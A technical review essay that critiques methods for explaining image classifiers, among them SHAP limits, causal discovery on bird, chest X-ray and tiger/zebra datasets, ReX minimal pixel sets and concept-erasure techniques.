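*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of others. If two features carry the same information, retraining can produce a model that relies on the other one. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then either change after retraining or leave the two features unranked.

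*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature's SHAP value can be zero for every example in a dataset even though the model depends on that feature. This can happen because marginal averaging includes impossible inputs, and the model's behaviour on them can cancel the real effect. The paper also proves that if the value is zero for every combination of feature values, possible or not, the model does not depend on the feature. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating SHAP. That is easy for a table, but shuffling each pixel position separately across a collection of photographs would produce coloured static.

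### Is the causal model the correct answer?

The suppressor example suggests that nobody can interpret even a two-feature model without knowing how its inputs arise. Karimi's claim that the causal model is the correct answer extends this idea to AI systems in general. Such a model, called a structural causal model, has an equation for each variable in terms of its causes, plus the probabilities of the background factors.

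Assuming there are no causal loops or unmeasured confounders, Karimi proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer six questions, which range from what explains the distribution of the data to why a decision would have differed. Karimi also proves that the true model is necessary for answering all six, because any other model gets at least one wrong.

Both theorems depend heavily on their definitions. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so sufficiency follows almost immediately. For necessity, Karimi assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is close to the conclusion. Karimi denies that this makes the result empty and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, an ideal that researchers approach without reaching.

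Sufficiency is of limited help for image classifiers. A developer already has an exact causal model of the network, since its weights and equations give the output for any change to the pixels. The developer can use this model to answer any "what if" question about the input, but it explains nothing to a person. Karimi accepts that a perfect pixel-level model would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts.

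The assumption of no unmeasured confounders becomes doubtful in that translation, as the forgotten circle in the artificial example showed. Karimi also acknowledges the problems of faithfulness and equivalent graphs, and adds that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Necessity applies only to someone who wants correct answers to all six questions. The rule "V or C" predicts the effect of erasing any shape from a bars-and-circles picture equally well whether horizontal bars cause vertical ones or the two share a common cause, so a person who asks only about the classifier doesn't need to know which is true. But someone who wants to know why the classifier learned to subtract the brightness of the grass needs to know about the lighting. Karimi similarly concedes that the causal knowledge required depends on the user's aim and that correlations may be enough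 for spotting patterns or biases.

Karimi also discusses an objection to structural causal models themselves. People naturally ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, which is hard to express as setting a variable to a value. Removing a zebra from a photograph raises the same difficulty, because the question does not specify what should replace it.

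## Comparisons on annotated photographs and X-rays

Nobody knows the true causal model behind a real collection of images, so researchers who have run causal discovery and attribution on the same images have judged the results mainly by whether they look sensible. Sani and colleagues did this for birds and chest X-rays, and Rawal and colleagues for tigers and zebras. Causal discovery and attribution gave different answers each time. Some of the differences are harmless, but the causal graphs for X-rays and tigers also have problems that are easy to miss when the results look plausible.

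### Birds

The bird collection contains 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Sani and colleagues merged related species into nine groups, such as sparrows, and left out birds that fitted none. They then removed pictures from the larger groups, leaving 3,538. They trained a ResNet18 on 2,489 of these, and it classified 86.57% of the 529 test pictures correctly.

The table they gave to FCI had one column for the predicted group and 26 for attributes of the bird. Across the 50 resampled tables, wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable causes or possible causes of the prediction, followed by tail shape. Throat colour was a weaker candidate, and most other attributes had no stable link to the prediction. The researchers thought these results made sense but noted that they had no expertise in telling birds apart.

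Sani and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on the network with default settings. Both methods marked the bird's body without showing which of its properties mattered, so they found the heatmaps "largely uninformative" for their purpose. They based this judgment on a few example pictures and did not measure how well either method performed.

The heatmaps provide some information that the graph cannot. All 26 attributes describe the bird, not the background. If the network recognised some water birds by the water behind them, FCI's data would have no column for water, and FCI could at best indicate that something was missing, while a heatmap could mark the water directly. Heatmaps that mostly cover the bird are therefore modest evidence that the network uses the bird at all, which is an assumption built into the graph.

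The graph may also describe birds rather than the network. A bird's species affects its wings, tail and colours, and it also affects the prediction because the network is usually right. Species is therefore a common cause that is missing from the table. An attribute the network ignores will stay associated with the prediction unless FCI can hold fixed everything else that connects them, and FCI never held more than four attributes fixed. Wing shape could have ranked highest because it separates the nine groups well, whether or not the network uses it.

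The resampled tables also appear to include the pictures used for training, which makes this problem worse. Networks often fit their training pictures almost perfectly. If this one did, its prediction matched the label for about 96% of the 3,538 pictures. A graph of the prediction would then be hard to distinguish from a graph of the label.

A simple check would be to run FCI again with the label in place of the prediction. If wing shape and wing pattern rank highest again, the original result may be weak evidence about this network in particular. Sani and colleagues do not report such a check. The roughly 71 test pictures that the network got wrong would be the most informative, because their predictions and labels differ.

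Two details also affect how we should read the less stable edges. The researchers recorded missing attributes as a separate value, "missing". Annotators cannot see the back of a bird that faces the camera, so an edge from "back pattern" to the prediction could partly reflect the bird's pose. Resampling repeats some rows, which makes chance associations look stronger. For two unrelated yes-or-no columns, a test at the 5% level would find an association in about 17% of resampled tables on average. An edge that appears only occasionally is therefore very weak evidence.

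### X-rays and the choice of controls

The X-rays come from a hospital collection that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) introduced in *ChestX-ray8*. Sani and colleagues took 120 images in which a radiologist had marked pneumonia. For comparison they randomly chose 120 controls whose reports listed no findings, and later dropped one control because of missing information. They described each of the 239 images by seven findings:

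- atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue)
- cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart)
- effusion (fluid around the lung)
- infiltration (a hazy shadow in the lung)
- mass
- nodule
- pneumothorax (air around the lung)

A ResNet18 trained on these pictures reached a test accuracy of 74.55%. The researchers say they reserved 50 pictures for testing, but no number of correct classifications out of 50 gives that percentage. It matches 41 correct out of 55, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to 84%.

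FCI consistently identified atelectasis, infiltration and effusion as possible causes across 100 resampled tables. Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia, and because nodules, which they thought were probably irrelevant, played little part. LIME and SHAP marked large areas of the lung and could not separate one finding from another.

The controls are a problem because a "normal" X-ray in the collection has a zero for every disease, so all seven columns are zero for every control. The pneumonia X-rays could also have other findings. Of the 1,062 X-rays that Wang and colleagues' software labelled as pneumonia, 703 had at least one of them.

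This can make a finding look like a cause even if the network does not use it. Suppose 40 of the 120 pneumonia pictures show an effusion, and the network does not use effusions but correctly classifies 75% of the pneumonia pictures and 75% of the controls.

| Pictures | Number | Network outputs "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, with effusion | 40 | 30 |
| Pneumonia, without effusion | 80 | 60 |
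| Control, with effusion | 0 | 0 |
| Control, without effusion | 120 | 30 |

*An invented example, with 120 controls instead of 119 to keep the numbers round.*

The network outputs "pneumonia" for 30 of the 40 pictures with an effusion (75%) and 90 of the 200 without one (45%). The chi-square is 12, above the 5% cut-off of 3.84, so FCI keeps the line between effusion and the prediction. Within the pneumonia pictures, however, the effusion makes no difference to the prediction.

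An effusion still identifies a picture as one of the pneumonia cases when other findings are held fixed. Among pictures without atelectasis, for example, all the controls remain, and none of them has an effusion. When every common finding stays connected to the prediction and to the other findings, FCI draws Z o→ Ŷ, which counted as a possible cause.

The design favours common findings. In the example above, a finding must appear in at least 15 of the 120 pneumonia pictures to pass the cut-off. A finding that appears in only four gives a chi-square of about 1. If the resampled tables included training pictures that the network had memorised, the network could have classified 94% of all the pictures correctly, and a finding would need to appear in only about five pneumonia pictures.

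We can estimate the size of this effect from the frequencies of the findings in the whole collection. Suppose that each finding is as common among pneumonia patients as among everyone else, and that the network ignores it. The choice of controls is then the only source of association.

| Finding | Share of all X-rays | Expected among 120 pneumonia pictures | Chi-square | Stable possible cause in the study? |
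|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 9.5% | 11.4 | 9.2 | Yes |
| Effusion | 5.8% | 7.0 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Mass | 5.5% | 6.7 | 5.3 | No |
| Atelectasis | 5.3% | 6.4 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Pneumothorax | 2.6% | 3.1 | 2.4 | No |
| Nodule | 1.8% | 2.2 | 1.7 | No |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.9% | 1.1 | 0.9 | No |

*Calculated from the counts of Wang and colleagues, with 120 controls and an accuracy of 94%. The test is only approximate for such small numbers.*

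Four findings pass the cut-off, and the three that FCI picked are among them. *Exploratory associations between radiographic findings and metadata-derived proxies of 90-day follow-up* reports that infiltration, effusion and atelectasis are the three most common findings in a later, slightly larger version of the collection. An analyst could therefore have guessed the result of the X-ray experiment fairly well without knowing anything about the network.

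At 75% accuracy, the same calculation puts every finding below the cut-off. But the real findings are related to pneumonia. About 66% of the pneumonia X-rays in the collection had another finding, compared with 22% of the rest. If Sani and colleagues had drawn their controls from all X-rays without pneumonia, about 26 of the 119 would have had at least one finding.

### What selection does to the arrows

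*CauTion* (2026) notes that FCI can also handle selection bias, which arises when the variables affect which cases get into the data. Sani and colleagues mention that FCI's graphs can include extra edge types for selection bias, but call this irrelevant for their purposes. Selection bias was relevant in the X-ray experiment, because the data excluded patients who had an effusion but no pneumonia.

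Selection also weakens what can be concluded from a definite arrow Z → Ŷ. If selection may have occurred, the plain tail at Z means that Z affects either the prediction or whether the picture gets into the table. By design, every finding affected whether a picture got in. So although FCI drew definite arrows from the three main findings to the prediction in some resampled tables, those arrows do not establish that the network uses the findings. With only 239 pictures, the apparent independences behind such arrows may also be associations too weak to detect.

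The network may still use effusions. All the controls appeared healthy, so any visible sign of illness, including an effusion, was evidence of pneumonia in the training pictures. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) edited single findings into X-rays and found that other chest X-ray networks changed their predictions for diseases that had not been added. Sani and colleagues' graph may therefore be right about all three findings. But the table would look much the same if the graph were wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

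Researchers could strengthen the X-ray comparison by including controls with effusions and other findings but no pneumonia, and by adding the true diagnosis as a column in the data. In the invented example, FCI would then delete the line between effusion and prediction, because the two are independent once the diagnosis is held fixed.

The findings are also noisy because software extracted them from written reports. Wang and colleagues tested their software on human-annotated reports from another collection. When it labelled a report with infiltration, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 93% for effusion and 99% for atelectasis. It was right 87% of the time for "normal", so some controls may have had a disease that the table does not show. "Infiltration" describes a hazy shadow, which is how pneumonia often looks, so the label may partly be another name for what the network was supposed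 to detect.

### Tigers and zebras

Rawal and colleagues used Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal. They took 500 pictures of tigers and 500 of zebras and reduced the dataset's 85 attributes to 17. They ran the PC algorithm on a table of these attributes and the animal's class. Separately, they trained two networks to tell the animals apart and applied LIME to the better one, which had ten layers and an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

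PC found eleven attributes with a direct causal link to the class. The other six were agility, activity, behaviour, speed, food gathering and group living, and some of these were linked to the class indirectly. For example, food gathering affected diet, which affected the class. For LIME, the researchers showed one heatmap of a tiger and one of a zebra and listed four features as the most important.

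| Found by | Features |
|---|---|
| Both | Pattern, colour, fur |
| The graph only | Movement, size, strength, teeth, diet, habitat, "pedals", "physical" |
| LIME only | Head |

*"Pedals" probably refers to whether the animal walks on two legs or four.*

The overlap is less impressive than it looks, because LIME marked the animal's coat and the researchers interpreted that region as "pattern", "colour" and "fur". The head could not have appeared in the graph because "head" was not one of the 17 attributes.

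Rawal and colleagues point out that LIME cannot highlight diet, speed or strength because they are not physically present in the image. They conclude that causal discovery can "go beyond the simple pixel based perturbations" of LIME. This is not an advantage over LIME, because the two methods explain different things.

### A graph of the label

Rawal and colleagues' table contains the label and not the network's predictions, so the network had no influence on the graph.

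Their weaker network had three layers and an accuracy of 56%, barely better than guessing between two equally common animals. If they had used it for the comparison, the LIME heatmaps would probably have changed a lot, since they depend on the network. The causal graph would have been exactly the same however well the classifier performed, so it cannot show what the classifier uses.

Diet shows the problem with reading the graph as an explanation of the network. A network receives only pixels, so it can respond to diet only through something visible, such as a zebra with its head down in the grass. If a zookeeper fed a zebra different food and took the same photograph, the network would give the same output. The arrow is also a poor description of the world. A zebra eats grass because of the kind of animal it is, and changing its food would not change its species.

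Sani and colleagues avoided this error in their analysis because their table contained the prediction, although at one point they describe the three X-ray findings as possible causes of "the Pneumonia label".

The same group's study of aircraft is an even clearer case of explaining the label, because it involved no classifier. In *Causal Discovery for Image Datasets via Feature Extraction*, Rawal, Raglin and colleagues ran PC on 1,000 aircraft in satellite images, using nine attributes and a label of "military" or "civilian". PC found six attributes with direct effects on the label, including the number of engines, wing shape and FAA class, a category used by the US aviation authority. Such a graph may help someone who wants to know how military and civilian aircraft differ. But changing an airliner's FAA class would not make it a military aircraft, so even here the arrows are hard to read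 as causes.

### Attributes that belong to the class

Another problem with the tiger and zebra study is its attribute values. In the bird collection, people recorded attributes for each photograph. Animals with Attributes 2 instead has 85 numeric values for each class of animal, according to ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the collection. These values come from a table that psychologists published in 1991, while the photographs date from 2016. The values cannot describe what is visible in a particular picture.

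*VL-Taboo* (2022) also notes that the collection has attributes only for classes. It used a model trained on images and text to compare each picture with the attributes of its class, and kept about 20 attributes that fitted the picture. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) instead derived the values for each picture from the table of classes. Rawal and colleagues write that they used attributes "for each image/class" but do not explain how each picture got its values.

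If they copied the values from the table of classes, the data looked like this:

| Pictures | Label | Diet | Habitat | Walks on four legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tigers | Tiger | Meat | Forest | Yes |
| 500 zebras | Zebra | Grass | Grassland | Yes |

*A simplified illustration.*

Every column is then either constant or a copy of the label. "Walks on four legs" and "has stripes" would both be constant, since they are true of both animals, and a constant column is not associated with anything. Diet matches the label perfectly, but so does habitat, and no analysis of these 1,000 rows could tell which of them matters. Adding more pictures would not help, because the table would still contain only two different rows.

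PC is unreliable on such data, as the example of striped and patterned coats showed. According to *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023), PC can delete the line from a direct cause to its effect when another variable completely determines that cause.

With tigers and zebras, holding habitat fixed also fixes the label and the diet, so PC would delete the line between diet and label. It would keep deleting lines this way until the label had at most one neighbour, but in the published graph the label has eleven. Either the values varied between pictures of the same animal in a way the paper does not describe, or the independence tests failed on duplicate columns. In either case, the eleven arrows are not good evidence of causes, because the reader does not know what the variation in the table represents.

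The directions of the arrows are doubtful for a related reason. PC infers that two attributes both point to the label mainly when the attributes are independent of each other but become dependent once the label is held fixed. But any two attributes that distinguish tigers from zebras will be associated in a dataset of tigers and zebras. This association fits the label determining the attributes much better than the attributes determining the label.

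The aircraft study does not have the copying problem because its dataset includes annotations for individual aircraft. Two civilian aircraft can have different numbers of engines, so PC has some variation to analyze.

Rawal and colleagues call the tiger and zebra study a simple proof of concept and recommend that a person check and interpret the explanations. They also note that most observational datasets have no known correct answers. In *Causal Discovery for Observational Image Datasets*, they suggest a more promising use for this kind of comparison, which is to look for bias in the data or the model. For instance, if a sound causal graph had no arrow from the background to the label but heatmaps kept marking the background, the network would probably have learned a shortcut. This works only if the attributes describe individual pictures and correspond to something a heatmap can mark.

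### Different questions, different units and errors

Few studies so far directly compare a learned causal graph with heatmaps, and the word "causal" in a title can be misleading. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines a causal explanation as a minimal set of pixels that alone makes the classifier output the original class. This explains one prediction in terms of pixels, so it is closer to a heatmap than to a causal graph. The paper does not claim that its explanations are easier to understand than others.

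In the bird, X-ray and tiger studies, most of the disagreements do not require us to decide which method is right.

| Disagreement | Main source | What would help to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The bird graph has arrows from wing shape and wing pattern, but heatmaps mark the body | Different units | Changing the wing's pattern without changing its shape |
| The X-ray graph has three findings, but heatmaps mark large parts of the lung | Different units, and possibly an error in the graph | Controls that have findings but no pneumonia |
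| The tiger graph includes diet and strength, but LIME does not | Different questions, since the graph is about the label | Running causal discovery on the network's predictions |
| LIME marks the head, but the graph does not include it | Different units | Adding the head to the list of attributes |
| The tiger graph includes teeth and habitat, but LIME's main features do not | Unclear | Changing the teeth or the background and running the network again |

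The disagreement over diet is an error only if someone reads the arrow as describing the network. In the X-ray graph, however, the outcome was the network's prediction, so if the network ignores effusions, the graph is misleading about the prediction it was meant to explain.

Teeth and habitat are the most interesting cases because both can be visible in a photograph. Rawal and colleagues note that the tiger's teeth and paws were visible in their example, but LIME gave them less weight than the head. This does not contradict the graph, since a feature can distinguish tigers from zebras without the network using it. The network may also use teeth in other photographs. For habitat, LIME's main features did not include the background in either example, whereas the zebra network that Schrouff and colleagues studied did respond to grass. One could test whether Rawal and colleagues' network also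 responds to the background by putting the same zebra in front of a forest and checking whether the score changes.

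## Experiments that change the image and watch the prediction

A researcher can easily replace the background behind a zebra with a forest and run the classifier again. Few subjects of causal study allow such a direct test. An epidemiologist cannot make people smoke for thirty years, or observe the same person both with and without smoking. A trained classifier always gives the same output for the same picture, and earlier pictures don't affect later outputs. A researcher can therefore compare the outputs for a picture and its edited copy and attribute the whole difference to the edit.

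Causal discovery from observation is still useful when experiments are impossible. An auditor may have a hospital's stored X-rays and the model's past outputs but no access to the model. Some concepts are also very hard to edit. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, measuring the effect of gender on a classifier that recognises doctors would require replacing each male doctor with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way. A learned graph can also help choose which edits to try first, since the 26 bird concepts allow only 26 single edits but about 67 million combinations.

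### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the prediction

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool that looks for a small set of pixels sufficient for a prediction. Its causal model has two layers. The first has one variable per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a fixed value such as black replaces it. The second is a single variable O, which is 1 if the classifier gives the partly hidden picture the same class as the original and 0 otherwise. The model omits the network's internal layers, so ReX needs only the classifier's outputs.

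A set of pixels is an explanation if it meets two conditions:

- When only these pixels are visible, O = 1.
- No smaller set within it also gives O = 1.

A picture can have several explanations. A pixel's responsibility is 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. Chockler and colleagues prove that computing exact explanations is intractable in general, so ReX approximates them:

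1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on the 14 partial pictures that show one, two or three of them.
3. Score each rectangle's responsibility. A rectangle that is sufficient alone gets 1, and two that are needed together get 0.5 each.
4. Cut the responsible rectangles into four again and repeat. If two are needed together, leave one whole while cutting the other. Stop when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces score the same.
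5. Do all of this for 20 random starting cuts, spread each piece's score evenly over its pixels and average the results.
6. Start from a blank picture and reveal pixels in order of their scores until the classifier returns the original class.

(The paper's pseudocode counts hidden rectangles instead, which would give 1 to each of two rectangles that are needed together. Its definition and worked example both give 0.5.)

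ReX's result is sufficient for the classification but may contain a few unnecessary pixels. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of the middle, the rear tyre alone was enough for the classifier to predict "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. ReX could miss an important pixel surrounded by unimportant ones, because it would discard the piece of the image containing that pixel. Chockler and colleagues say this can happen with pictures designed to fool a classifier but that they have not seen it in practice.

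### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* adds two related definitions. A necessary set is a smallest set of pixels whose removal changes the class. A complete set is a smallest set that is both sufficient and necessary. These definitions can distinguish the two artificial classifiers from earlier, "V or C" and "H and V", for which Shapley values and FCI gave matching results. For a picture that contains all the shapes, with blank background in place of hidden ones, the sets are:

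| | Classifier "V or C" | Classifier "H and V" |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient sets | {V} and {C} | {H, V} |
| Responsibility of each relevant shape | 1 | 0.5 |
| Necessary sets | {V, C} | {H} and {V} |
| Complete set | {V, C} | {H, V} |

*Calculated from the definitions, treating each shape as one unit.*

The sufficient sets show that either shape is enough for one classifier and that the other classifier needs both. The complete sets alone would not show this.

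A sufficient set of pixels is guaranteed to produce the class only while the rest of the image is hidden. In one example, a few pixels of a ladybird were enough for a ResNet50 network to output "ladybug". Revealing 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the output to "eft", a young newt, although the network classified the whole photograph as "ladybug". Image classifiers are therefore not monotonic, which means that revealing more of an image can change the class and then change it back.

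The network's confidence can also be very low when it sees only a sufficient set. For a photograph of a washbasin, its confidence was 0.60 for the whole picture, 0.04 for the sufficient set and 0.76 for the complete set. It classified the picture without the complete set as "toilet seat". Reproducing the original confidence required 82% of the picture, including pixels that lowered the score. A tiny sufficient set is therefore enough to make a class the top choice, but it may explain very little of the network's confidence.

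### How ReX compares with heatmaps

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with seven or eight attribution methods on three networks and four image collections. Heatmaps score every pixel and do not select a set, so the researchers ranked the pixels by each method's scores and revealed them in that order, as in step 6. On ImageNet photographs, the average share of the picture needed was:

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT (transformer) | ConvNeXt |
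|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX, which tries to minimise the number of pixels, needed the fewest in all 12 combinations of network and collection. Shapley values and gradients measure other things, so heatmaps based on them can differ from ReX's without being wrong. Kernel SHAP's poor result probably also reflects its default settings. When Krishna and colleagues gave Kernel SHAP and LIME the same regions, the two methods' rankings agreed closely, so Shapley values themselves are unlikely to have caused such a large gap.

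The results were closer on the insertion curve, which tracks the network's confidence as pixels are added from most to least important. A larger area under the curve is better. ReX had the largest area in seven of the 12 combinations and LIME in the other five, including all four that used the transformer. Chockler and colleagues reject the opposite test, which deletes the most important pixels first and gives a better score when confidence falls quickly. A starfish photograph with four separate sufficient sets keeps its class until all four are damaged, so a map that correctly marks all four can score badly.

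They also pasted black patches onto photographs where this did not change the class. For ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. This is good evidence that ReX avoids irrelevant areas. ReX's overlap with human-drawn outlines of the main object is harder to interpret, because an accurate explanation should fall partly outside the outline if the network uses the background. In one collection, 62% of ReX's explanation fell inside the outline, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM.

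*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* similarly compares ReX with LIME and Grad-CAM. Sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image with ReX's ranking and 14% with LIME's. With Grad-CAM's ranking, they covered about 5% on ResNet50 but 61% on a transformer. For complete sets that also reproduced the original confidence, the averages were much closer, at 53%, 54% and 59%. The methods differ mainly in which pixels they rank first, and this matters less when a set has to cover half the image.

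Both papers report averages, so they do not show how often ReX and a heatmap would lead a reader to different conclusions about the same photograph.

### Are pixels causally independent?

ReX assumes that changing one pixel does not change any other. Chockler and colleagues argue that this assumption is accurate for images, not just convenient. When a person walks in front of a bus, the visible parts of the bus stay the same. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but covering some of them breaks the correlation without changing the others.

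The argument holds for an existing image and agrees with Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal averages. It does not apply to causes that act before the photograph is taken, such as fog, which changes many pixels at once and is not represented by any set of pixels in the ReX model. It also does not settle what to put in a hidden region.

Concepts are less independent than pixels. Removing a zebra's head also removes its teeth, and removing its body also removes the stripes on it. Chockler and colleagues accept that their independence assumption may fail for networks designed to work with concepts.

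### The effect of a concept

The causal concept effect compares a classifier's average score when a concept is put into the pictures with its average score when the concept is taken out. Goyal and colleagues write an image as I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε), where the Cs are concepts, ε is random variation and g is the process that turns them into pixels. The effect depends on g because the same concept can enter a picture in different ways. For example, pasting one fixed image of a car into a street scene is a different intervention from having a car drive into the street. The definition also requires changing C₀ while leaving the other concepts alone, which is impossible if C₀ and another concept exclude each other.

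Without an intervention, an analyst can measure only the observed difference, E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0]. Suppose 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars are red, and a classifier responds only to direction. It outputs "horizontal" for 60% of red bars and 40% of green ones. The observed difference is 0.20, even though colour has no effect on the output.

Goyal and colleagues trained networks on bar pictures with different amounts of bias. They also pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, two classes that are easy to confuse. In both cases they could change the concept exactly and measure its true effect on the prediction. They compared this effect with the observed difference, TCAV and two estimates that use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a short code and rebuilds them. Their autoencoder also received the class and the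 concept as inputs. For one estimate, it generates pairs of new pictures, with and without the concept, using the same random code for both pictures in a pair. For the other, it encodes a real picture and rebuilds it with the concept flipped.

| Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Observed difference | Generated pairs | Rebuilt pictures | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% red | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
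| Bars, 99% and 1% red | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% red | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Bathrooms and showers, 60% and 40% with object | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms and showers, 95% and 5% with object | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

The observed difference overstated the effect every time. With the weakest bias, the network did not use colour, and the whole association came from confounding. With the strongest, the network had partly learned to use colour, so confounding explained only part of the association. A correlation in the training data can therefore mislead an analyst about whether a network uses a feature, and can also cause the network to use it.

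TCAV scores are shares of pictures, not sizes of effects, so a score of 0.72 beside an effect of 0.13 is not necessarily an error. The score of 0.76 in the first row is clearer evidence against TCAV, since colour had no effect there. Goyal and colleagues did not include heatmaps in these comparisons. They regarded confounding as a problem mainly for explanations of whole classes.

The generated pairs gave estimates close to the true effect in both datasets, but the rebuilt pictures often gave estimates that were far too low, such as 0.04 instead of 0.39. Incomplete edits would produce this error. Someone who had only the rebuilt pictures might have concluded that the network ignored colour.

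The true effect is rarely known for real datasets, so Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check is a strong reason to distrust an estimate, but passing both is weaker evidence in its favour because the generator could still mix up two real concepts.

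### Removing concepts from photographs

*OCCAM* combines three existing models, so it doesn't need a dataset with recorded concepts. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts in a photograph, a second model outlines each one, and a third fills the outlined area with plausible background. A concept's score is how much the classifier's confidence falls after this change. OCCAM stores the scores for a whole dataset in a knowledge graph that links concepts, images and classes, so users can look up which concepts matter most for a class on average. These links come from experiments on the classifier, unlike the arrows that PC or FCI infers from independence tests.

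The evaluation compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that locates concepts using the network's internal activations. Both methods removed their concepts from the same 15,380 pictures. On ResNet50, removing one concept lowered confidence by an average of 47% for OCCAM and 44% for CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept in each picture lowered it by 94% for OCCAM and 84% for CE-FAM.

Those large drops are less informative than they appear. In the paper's macaw example, the concepts with the largest effects include "parrot", "tropical bird" and "macaw", while "beak" and "eye" have little effect. Removing the whole bird from the photograph removes nearly everything the classifier could reasonably use. To learn how the network recognises parrots, we need to know the effects of the bird's parts and properties.

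In another test, OCCAM removed up to three influential concepts from photographs and measured the accuracy of models that match images with text. The accuracy of one CLIP model fell from 69% to 23% after one removal, 11% after two and 7% after three. SigLIP, a similar model, fell from 78% to 29%, 17% and 14% after the same numbers of removals. The removed regions clearly matter, but a comparison with random regions of the same size would show how much of the drop depends on which regions are removed.

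The researchers checked for artefacts by comparing the overall statistics of original and edited pictures, and found very little difference. This suggests that the edited pictures look natural as a group, but it does not show that each edit changed only the named concept. OCCAM's editing method often cannot change one concept alone. For example, "youth" was one of SigLIP's top concepts for volleyball photographs, and cutting it out of a photograph also removes the young person's face, hair or body. OCCAM names the regions it identifies, but like a heatmap, it cannot separate a wing's pattern from its shape.

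OCCAM's evaluation uses Grad-CAM only to convert OCCAM's outlines into graded maps, then compares the maps' positions with outlines drawn by people. It does not test whether heatmaps identify the same influential concepts as OCCAM.

### Erasing concepts inside the network

Editing the network's internal representation of a picture, rather than the picture itself, can separate concepts that share pixels. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* to find combinations of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. These correspond to the sufficient and necessary sets of pixels above.

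The method treats an image's representation as a list of numbers, z, and each concept as a direction in the same space. To find the directions, it gives phrases about each concept to the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a shared space. A linear map translates between CLIP and the network under study. One of the method's three ways of erasing concepts makes the smallest change to z that sets its component along each erased direction to zero and keeps its components along the other concept directions the same. The rest of the network then turns the edited representation into a prediction.

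Checking every combination of 200 or 300 concepts is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that the last part of the network is monotonic, meaning that if some concepts are enough for a prediction, restoring more never changes it. A single run of that part then replaces an enormous number of checks. They report experimental evidence for this assumption, but the ladybird example shows that it is false for pixels, so it needs checking for each new network.

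They tested CLIP and two other types of network on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. Each explanation applied to a group of pictures on which the network behaved the same way, such as "deer, correctly classified". Searches could find hundreds of explanations for a single picture, but in most groups 10 or fewer were enough to cover every picture. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more pictures than larger sets. For example, "harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships, and "forest" for some pictures of deer. If these results are right, the networks can recognise some classes from the setting alone.

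Other results are hard to believe. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations for satellite images of annual crops. One of the top explanations for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The direction labelled "fairy" probably represents something else in satellite images, although the network could have learned strange associations. Canizales and colleagues suggest that errors in the map to CLIP, rather than the networks' own logic, may explain why one type of network had more implausible explanations. The method doesn't produce edited images that people could use to check.

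The results also depend on the erasure method. For correctly classified cars, the same search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per picture with one method and 92 with another. Erasure does intervene on the network, but it is labelled correctly only to the extent that the direction it removes represents the named concept.

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, intervene on the connections between a network's units and build a graph from those with a statistically significant effect on the output. Across 1,000 runs with different strengths of intervention, 98% to 100% of the units in the graphs appeared every time. The graphs are stable, but their nodes are units of the network and have no names that a person would understand. In one example, where a network mistook a white wolf for a malamute, the units they found marked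 the head and body, while several heatmaps were noisy or failed to mark anything useful.

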